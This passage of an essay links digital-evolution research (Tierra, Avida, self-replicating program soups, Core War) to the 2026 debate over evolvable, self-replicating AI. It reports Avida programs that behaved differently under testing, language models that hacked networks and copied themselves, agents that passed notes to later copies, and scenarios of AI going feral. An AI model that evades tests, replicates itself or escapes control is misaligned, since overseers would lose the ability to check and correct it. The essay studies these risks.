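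In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs. His measure depends on how many programs behave in the same way. If 60 of a program's 80 instructions must be exactly as they are and the other 20 could be anything, there are 32²⁰ equivalent programs, and the complexity is 60 instructions, or 300 bits. Padding therefore makes a program longer but no more complex. Standish ran programs against each other in pairs to decide which ones behaved alike.

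He applied this to a run of six billion instructions that did not penalize longer programs. Programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, the highest of the 26 types he compared, and one type with 397 instructions scored only 34. This is the most direct evidence against Ray's claim, though it comes from a single run that Standish did not consider especially long. It also concerns only complexity, and evolution could in principle keep producing new forms without making them more complex. Standish thought that Tierra failed to do this as well, writing that systems of its kind "ultimately peter out", probably because they exhaust a simple environment.

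A later system, Geb, did pass the test for class 3. Its creator, Alastair Channon, then looked for weaknesses in the test and mainly criticised how it used the shadow to correct for luck. He devised a version that corrects for luck separately for each component, and Geb passed that too. The current procedure also resets the shadow at intervals to match the real population, because otherwise the two diverge and the comparison is no longer useful.

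De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied this procedure to a simulation of agents that eat each other and clone themselves. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs, but all 20 failed once the results were corrected for luck. The researchers judged the curves by eye and counted individual genes, and they accept that counting whole agents or species might give a different answer. They describe Geb as one of the few programs to have shown signs of open-endedness, but think that no artificial system has matched life on Earth. That seems right, since Geb has kept accumulating adaptations for as long as anyone has watched it, but has done far less than the biosphere.

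### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra began with a replicator that Ray had designed. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands. They repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran them as a single program that could rewrite itself, and split it back into two. In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

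The researchers argued that these replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other, rather than from lucky starting strings or random mutation. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, and they were very rare at the start, occurring in only 3 of 1,000 runs of 128 rounds.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, who include two authors of the earlier study, have since revised this explanation. The earlier study could detect replicators only after they had taken over. The new one tested individual programs directly, by running each beside random code for five generations and checking how much of it survived. It compared how many programs had to be tested, on average, to find the first replicator:

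| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |

Interaction is therefore better at producing replicators than completely random bytes, but worse than random bytes with a better mix of commands. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because they spread by copying themselves over other programs. On this account, short replicators first appear by luck, and selection acts on them once they start to spread.

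A long replicator is much less likely to appear by chance than a short one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no replicators in a language called SUBLEQ, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they inserted one themselves, it often took over.

Replicators also emerged from random code for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, running in emulation. Early ones copied themselves two bytes at a time, and later ones that used the processor's block-copy commands usually replaced them. This is evidence that a real machine language need not be too brittle to evolve. However, the programs were only 16 bytes long, and the emulator redirected any attempt to use memory outside the shared space, so stray addresses did no damage.

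Two further studies in 2026 used 32-byte Z80 programs. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made every instruction use energy and added a command for stealing energy from a partner. A fifth of the stolen energy was lost in the transfer. Stealing became rare, even when programs met at random, whereas Ray's parasites had flourished. Programs that stole drained the energy they needed to finish copying themselves. The study calls programs that don't steal cooperative, although they still reproduce by overwriting others.

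In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues gave programs that could calculate a particular polynomial more chances to interact, but left them to evolve their own means of copying. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. More compact replicators later replaced them, and did so faster when there were polynomials to solve, because they had room for the calculation. When the researchers removed the block-copy commands, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. Populations working on separate problems solved only the simplest polynomials unless programs occasionally moved between populations, carrying partial solutions. The 32-byte length still limited how complex any program could become.

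## How is this history used in arguments about AI systems that copy themselves?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew on Tierra and similar systems to argue that AI could become dangerous by evolving. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, appeared in the journal PNAS, and The Living Library reprints its abstract. The argument has four steps:

1. Programs that reproduced freely in digital evolution experiments developed cheating, parasitism and deception. Nobody designed these strategies, and even very simple programs evolved them.
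2. AI systems are acquiring what natural selection requires. Developers already improve prompts and models by making variants and keeping the best, and some AI agents can modify or deploy themselves.
3. If AI systems reproduce outside human control, selection will favour whatever helps them multiply, including deceiving people. Attempts to eradicate them will favour the ones that are hardest to eradicate, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.
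4. People should therefore secure control over AI reproduction now, while they still have it.

None of these steps requires AI to be as intelligent as people, so the danger could come earlier than most discussions of AI risk assume.

The paper distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people choose what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with crops. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls reproduction. Tierra is one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem because Ray did not choose which programs reproduced. However, it was sealed, and Ray had written its rules.

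The first step is slightly overstated. Ray's rules made parasitism easy, but stealing became rare in one of the 2026 experiments with Z80 programs. Whether selfishness helps a replicator depends on its environment, and nobody knows what environment AI replicators would face.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had made a stronger claim in 2023, arguing that competition among companies and armed forces would favour selfish AI even while people were still choosing which systems to build. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. The first agent will tend to get better results, and other companies will copy it. Müller and his co-authors claim only that AI development is getting close to this kind of evolution.

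### Is AI domesticated?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that people with foresight do the selecting, and that these people mostly want AI to be helpful and obedient. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, compares this with the domestication of dogs. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so dogs became docile. Some breeders wanted dogs that would attack other animals, and bred those as well. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI could be gravely dangerous if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human supervision.

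Both sides therefore fear an ecosystem scenario but disagree about how near it is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers the objections that *Evolvable AI* raises against the comparison with domestication. One objection is that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess computers now far outplay people and are no harder to control. This is a weak example because a chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays. An agent that writes software and uses the Internet gains ways of escaping control as it improves. Boudry's more general point, that greater ability does not by itself create a drive to escape, still holds.

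Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces), and some users will select models that evade filters or attack computers. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central direction, and that criminals who select AI for bad purposes are still breeders. That is true, but selecting AI to evade filters makes it harder to control, even if the process is called breeding.

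They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It tests each new version and keeps the useful ones as possible parents. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He is right about this case, since none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment.

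Boudry condensed these arguments into *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter that PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply from the original authors. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, and add that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He cites the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the dispute matters less for that ban than for how tightly governments should regulate ordinary AI development.

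Two Indian researchers took up a practical problem that the exchange had left open. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until they can measure it. They would examine five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can start new instances of itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist
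- what produces variation
- what selects among the variants
- which outside resources, such as cloud computers, it can reach

They would also require developers to keep records of descent, as pedigree breeders do, and bar AI systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own. They do not set thresholds for how much of each property would be too much.

### How breeding can misfire

Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but notes that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. An episode in Avida, a digital evolution system that grew out of Tierra, makes that comparison less reassuring.

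The physicist Christoph Adami started Avida in the 1990s. According to *Digital Evolution* (2003), he regarded Tierra as a proof of concept and wanted a system for controlled experiments, like those biologists do with bacteria. Avida's programs copy themselves and mutate, but each has a private memory, so a program cannot simply borrow its neighbour's copying routine as Tierra's parasites did. Researchers can also choose which tasks to reward. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes a set-up in which programs could earn a faster processor, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of nine logical operations, such as AND and OR. Avida's programs therefore do their own copying, but people decide much of what makes them successful.

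Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, once tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them but to copy quickly everywhere else. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of such anecdotes, is the standard source for the story.

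Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. He finally solved the problem by watching each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any program that suddenly copied faster than its ancestors.

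These programs had no intelligence and no intention to deceive, but the test favoured those that behaved differently during testing. This bears on Boudry's argument that deception is a disadvantage for AI systems because developers retrain them when they find them deceiving people. Retraining works against deception that developers notice, but it could favour deception that they miss. The analogy is limited because Ofria's programs evolved over a great many generations, while an AI company releases only a few versions of a model.

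Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tried selection on language models directly. They ran populations of 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their system prompts (the model's standing instructions). In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem and received 100 units of currency for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

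| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging for tokens almost destroyed accuracy, although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The model needed to write out its working to get the sums right, and the surviving prompts discouraged this with phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had access to the payment rules, so no agent was scheming. Accuracy tended to rise in the neutral condition, so selection caused the fall, not the rewriting.

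The experiment partly supports Hendrycks, because a market selected for a harmful trait that nobody wanted. But the agents did not reproduce themselves, and the researchers wrote the market's rules. Customers who checked the answers they received would also have stopped paying. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in some fields people cannot check, or don't bother.

Searching harder does not correct a badly chosen goal. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show this with a mathematical model in which each individual takes one of two actions. The environment then decides which action succeeds, and everyone who took the other one leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a population grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of it takes that action. A population in which a fraction f takes it loses, on average, this much growth per generation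 (in natural logarithms):

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.7 but the agents evaluate themselves against a target of 0.5. The loss at f = 0.5 is about 0.08, so the population's growth factor is about 8% smaller each generation than it could be. If the agents try more variants of themselves per generation, they reach 0.5 sooner, but the loss there stays the same. Natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Developers can change a wrong target if they notice it, so the result is most worrying when the error looks like progress.

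### Malware as a precedent

Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose. He does not expect a catastrophe, and he cites computer viruses as a precedent. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, but they have always caught up long before it infected every computer. After decades, neither side has won outright. Boudry expects the same with feral AI, especially if defenders have obedient AI systems to help them.

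The history of computer viruses and worms is good evidence that defenders can keep up with human attackers. It is weaker evidence that they could keep up with programs that evolve, because people wrote both the new viruses and the new defences. Cohen's viruses and the Morris worm did not evolve, and even viruses that scramble their own code follow a method that a programmer devised. Defenders also noticed the Morris worm quickly because it overloaded the computers it reached, and a slower replicator might not do that.

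Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but in digital worlds they sometimes did. Some of Barricelli's parasites used up their hosts and then died out, and Tierra's hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites they exploited. Those worlds were tiny and offered few places to escape, so they may exaggerate the danger. Boudry acknowledges that early humans wiped out several species of large animals, but he expects feral AI to face opponents that are also intelligent. His forecast of a bounded arms race therefore depends on defenders having AI that is capable enough and trustworthy.

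### Copying and its cost

An AI replicator would have to install and start a working copy of itself that could do the same in turn. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that language models could do this across a network. However, Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that the researchers had told the models to replicate and had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model it tested that could spread through a simulated network. The target machines in that network required no login, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

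Some of the models in the first study did not copy themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81%, but it installed Qwen, another company's open-weight model. In von Neumann's terms, Claude was a builder working from another machine's tape. Qwen installing Qwen does count as self-reproduction, and the two Qwen models in the study had success rates between 6% and 33%.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that such copying by AI systems did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They call the copying unauthorized, although the researchers had asked for it.

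Copying an AI model also takes far more data and memory than copying a worm. An expert quoted by Live Science put the weights in the first study at about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than two and a half hours, and transfers this large would probably look suspicious on a monitored network. The new computer also needs enough memory to run the model, which few ordinary computers have.

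Smaller models would need less hardware to run. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that a small open-weight model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and expected the number of infected devices to double every few days. This is slower than the Morris worm spread, but doubling every three days would turn one infected device into about a thousand within a month.

### Where useful variation could come from

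An AI model that copies its weights exactly does not evolve, however far it spreads, but it could still pass on changes in its prompts, software or notes. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes on what they had learned for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This kind of inheritance can improve performance even without natural selection.

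Shortly before Ray built Tierra, Steen Rasmussen added random mutation to a version of Core War, but *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* reports that it produced too many unstable programs for scientific experiments. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors argue that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and then find code that provides them, rather than changing code at random. This would resemble the way bacteria acquire resistance by taking genes from other bacteria.

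In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of variation in Core War. They gave a language model a short manual for the game and a program, and asked for changes that might improve the program. A simulator scored each new version in battle, and the researchers kept the best program of each behavioural type as a possible parent for later versions. They ran 1,000 of these steps against each of 294 human-written programs.

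The model's first attempts beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. After evolution, the new programs as a group could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human programs, but a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, probably because it had adapted to one opponent. In a longer experiment, each new program also faced earlier winners. Later programs then did better against human programs they had not faced before, and one beat or tied with about 85% of them.

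Kumar and colleagues argue that random mutation would search far more slowly, because most random changes break a program. But people still set the rule of selection. The surviving programs shared a fixed reward at every step of a battle, so they scored more by lasting longer and eliminating opponents, and these scores decided which programs became parents. The language model neither changed nor made copies of itself. The experiment was therefore a case of breeding, and it is better evidence that language models can supply useful variation than that AI would become selfish in an open environment.
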